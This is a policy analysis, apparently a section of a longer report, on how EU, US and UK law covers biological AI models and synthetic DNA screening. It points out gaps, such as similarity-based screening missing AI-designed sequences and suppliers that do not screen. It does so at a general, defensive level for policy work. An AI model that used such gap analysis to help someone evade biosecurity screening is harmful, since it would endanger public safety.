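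A biological model can still be part of a high-risk system. If a company builds a DNA model into a test that doctors use to find out whether a mutation causes disease, the company may have to manage the test's risks and show that it is accurate. But those requirements concern wrong diagnoses, not whether the model could help someone design a virus. They also don't apply to anyone who downloads the same model for another purpose.

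Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. None of these areas covers biological design, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add it.

### Export control

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Exporters need authorisation for anything listed in Annex I, which includes certain pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the annex doesn't include the weights or software of biological AI models.

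Under Article 4, an exporter also needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for use in biological weapons. An exporter that already knows of such an intended use must inform the authorities. A protein model's absence from the list would therefore not by itself make it lawful for a company to sell the model to a foreign weapons programme.

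Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological foundation models to the EU's export control list to stop them from spreading across borders. This would do little about open-weight models, because a general note in Annex I exempts software in the public domain. It could cover exporting the weights of the two larger versions of ESM3 from the EU. But ESM3 and Evo 2 come from American developers, so US export law matters more for them. The EU's list also generally follows international agreements, so the Commission would normally need other countries to agree first.

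Export control can't prevent misuse inside the EU, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. Downloading a model in Lyon from a server in Frankfurt is not an export, and only the most sensitive listed items need authorisation to move between member states.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A sequence designed by a model is only text until someone makes the molecule. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialist companies, though some now make it themselves with benchtop machines. A supplier can check the sequence and the customer before shipping an order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

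The software compares an order with databases of known sequences. Under a US framework from 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 DNA letters. If the best match came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the stretch counted as a "sequence of concern", unless an identical one also occurred in an unregulated organism. Vaccine researchers order such sequences too, so a match doesn't prove bad intent, and the supplier also has to consider who the customer is.

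Unlike rules for models, screening works the same way whether the sequence came from a large model, a small one or no model at all. It still works after people have downloaded a model's weights.

The main weakness of screening is that it relies on sequence similarity. Related proteins in nature tend to have similar sequences, but a model can change most of a protein's sequence while keeping its function, as ProGen's enzymes showed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites a warning from NIST, the US standards institute, that current screening tools might not detect new AI-designed sequences of concern.

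Software that predicts what a sequence does, rather than what it resembles, would help. Biological models are good at this, so restricting access to them too broadly could also weaken the defence.

Coverage is another problem. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, then meeting both goals exactly would mean:

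0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all suppliers screening effectively

An attacker who knew which suppliers made up the other 28% could order from one of them. That is presumably why another goal is to keep attackers from identifying those suppliers.

### What the Biotech Act would require of suppliers

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is mostly about making the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive, but one part covers preventing misuse. The Commission argues that existing rules on exports, genetically modified microorganisms, workers' safety and AI leave gaps, and that screening requirements differ between member states.

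The proposal would allow suppliers to provide "biotechnology products of concern" only to people with a legitimate need for them. Annex I would list these products, and the recitals give certain DNA sequences and benchtop machines as examples. The United States adopted its own screening policy on 5 November 2026, and the table compares it with the proposal.

| | Biotech Act (proposal) | US policy of November 2026 |
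|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Anyone who supplies listed products, even free of charge, including universities | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they buy from |
| How do suppliers check customers? | By asking for identity, affiliation and intended use, and assessing legitimate need | By verifying that customers are legitimate |
| What happens to suspicious orders? | Suppliers must refuse them and report them within 24 hours | Suppliers screen orders to standards that NIST will develop |
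| What about benchtop machines? | New ones must have built-in screening | Grantees must buy them from certified suppliers |
| How would authorities enforce it? | Inspections, test purchases, and fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover | Certification of suppliers |

Warning signs under the proposal include a home delivery address, an unusual payment method and a request for special secrecy. Suppliers would have to keep records for three years. They could skip most checks for a customer they had verified within the past five years, unless the new order was very different.

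The proposal explicitly requires automatic sequence screening only for benchtop machines, but a DNA company would still need to screen its orders to tell which ones contained a listed sequence. If the final list defines sequences of concern by their similarity to known ones, a dangerous AI-designed sequence might not count, and the supplier would then have no duty to check the customer. The Commission could prevent this by defining these sequences partly by function, and the proposal would let it update the list by delegated act.

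### What the Biotech Act would do about AI models

The proposal would also set up an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, to monitor what AI models used in biology can do. If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model not covered by the AI Act posed "biological systemic risk", it would have to alert the Commission and the member states. Half the members could also issue an alert on their own initiative. If the AI Act did cover the model, the group would inform the Act's scientific panel instead.

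This would partly fix the AI Act's main problem with biological models. The group could raise a concern about a model that seemed dangerous, whether or not it was general-purpose, so a dispute over the status of a model such as Evo 2 wouldn't have to delay a warning. The group could also issue alerts about models that fall under the AI Act's research exemption.

However, an alert would have little legal force. The European Commission and the member states would have to take "appropriate measures", but the proposal gives them no specific power to make a developer test a model, restrict access to it or withdraw it. The fines apply to breaches of the rules on suppliers, which would not normally apply to a model's developer. The proposal includes new regulation among the Commission's possible responses, which suggests that the drafters saw monitoring as a first step.

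The draft also doesn't define "biological systemic risk", and its article on responding to alerts refers to a paragraph about dialogue between scientists and industry instead of the one about alerts. Lawmakers can easily correct the reference, but the missing definition matters more because the experts would have to decide for themselves how much danger justified an alert.

The proposal might also reach models through its list of products of concern. The definition of such a product includes software, and the Commission could add new categories to the list. If it added a type of biological model, anyone supplying such a model would have to verify every recipient, so developers could no longer publish its weights for anyone to download. That would be a stricter limit on release than anything in the AI Act. But the definition covers software "resulting from the application of science and technology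 to living organisms", and a developer could argue that its model results from applying computer science to data. The Commission gives no sign of planning to use the power this way.

The recitals are also evidence of how the Commission reads the AI Act. They describe biological AI models that the AI Act doesn't cover, including "more general models trained on large datasets of biological sequences" that people can adapt for many tasks. That description fits Evo 2 and ESM3 well. Five months after publishing its Guidelines, the Commission seems to have assumed that at least some broad biological models are outside the AI Act. A recital in a proposal for another law doesn't determine what the AI Act means, and this one names no model. But it makes it less likely that the Commission will soon classify such models as general-purpose.

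### When could the Biotech Act become law?

Parliament and the Council both have to approve the proposal. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it as still awaiting its next steps, and expected a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology, later in the year. In June, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported progress on a companion directive, which deals with genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. The biosecurity rules are in the regulation, which is a separate text.

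By early December 2026, neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have adopted a position on the regulation. The regulation would also change the rules on clinical trials, veterinary medicines and food safety, and a dispute over any of these could delay the biosecurity rules.

### The separate US threshold for biological models

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about certain AI models they were training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The reporting threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and 10^26 FLOP for other models.

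Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" had to be useful in a wide range of contexts. But until the Commerce Department set more detailed conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model above either threshold, so a company with a large DNA model couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that the model was too narrow.

The biological threshold was the same figure the Commission later chose for its indicative criterion. It clearly covered the largest ESM3 model but not the version anyone can download. The large Evo 2 model would have exceeded it too, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

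The order was also much weaker than the AI Act's safety duties. The order required companies to report the results of any safety tests, but it set no level of danger above which they couldn't release a model.

### What applies in the United States now?

The US Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has not passed a law giving federal agencies broad powers over AI. The only biosecurity programme with enforceable legal penalties covers certain pathogens and toxins. A July 2026 policy on high-risk research applies when scientists plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

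State law hasn't replaced the federal threshold for biological models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP that are designed for general use, so it leaves out specialised biological models, as the AI Act does.

The United States now relies mainly on DNA screening. The 2023 order also led to the 2024 screening framework, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. Under that framework, suppliers to federally funded projects attested to their own compliance. A new order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The November 2026 policy requires grantees to use certified suppliers. Its duties apply to suppliers and customers, not necessarily to the developers of biological models.

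*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several American experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubts that NIST has enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

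The policy also doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding. NTI wants Congress to extend it to them (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). In June, GEN (2026) had already published an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

The policy may have some effect in Europe before the Biotech Act does. The government will phase it in over 340 days, so it should apply in full by October 2027. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US requirements could spread screening worldwide, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. A European supplier that obtained certification to sell to American laboratories might well screen its European orders too. But an attacker would look for suppliers that don't sell to those laboratories, and they would have no such incentive to screen.

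A US Treasury proposal from October 2026 would apply more directly to biological software, but it concerns investment rather than safety, so an American developer could still publish such software. According to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026), the proposal would restrict American investment in certain foreign biotechnology, including some "computational or bioinformatics tools".

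### And in the United Kingdom?

The UK has no general AI law and no equivalent of the 2023 US threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, mostly general ones, for dangerous biological abilities, with the developers' cooperation. The government published voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA in October 2024, and Hopkins counts the UK, along with the EU and New Zealand, among the places with screening initiatives similar to the American one. These initiatives cover DNA orders, so they don't require a developer to assess a biological model before releasing it.

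### Is a threshold for one field better than a test of generality?

A threshold for biological models is the better way to decide which developers should look for biological dangers. Before training starts, developers know what data they will use and roughly how much compute they will need. They don't have to argue about how many distinct tasks a model performs. The threshold can also reflect how much compute is normal in biology, where even the largest models use far less than leading chatbots.

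It would still need careful drafting. The American wording covered "biological sequence data", which doesn't clearly include protein structures, even though some design models learn mainly from them. The word "primarily" caused another problem. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using 40% on DNA and the rest on ordinary text, the model wouldn't be primarily biological and would be far below 10^26 FLOP, so the company wouldn't have had to report it under the 2023 order. In the EU, the model would probably be general-purpose because it generates language, but it wouldn't reach the systemic-risk threshold.

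Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only the compute spent on biological data:

0.4 × (5 × 10^24) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 20 times the old US threshold, and adding more text to the training data wouldn't reduce it.

Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. Lawmakers could set a lower compute threshold for models trained on especially sensitive data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people, or cover those models regardless of compute. This would match the danger better than a single threshold for all biological models, but regulators would have to keep the list of sensitive data up to date.

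Chan and colleagues argue for linking responsibilities to what biological models can do. Those capabilities are the best basis for strict duties, such as limiting access to a model, because they reflect the danger itself. But regulators can't judge the capabilities of a model nobody has tested, and few suitable tests exist. A sensible law would therefore use compute and training data to decide who must notify the authorities and run basic tests, and impose stricter duties only if the results were worrying. Most developers of biological models would then have little to do, and it wouldn't matter whether their models were general-purpose.
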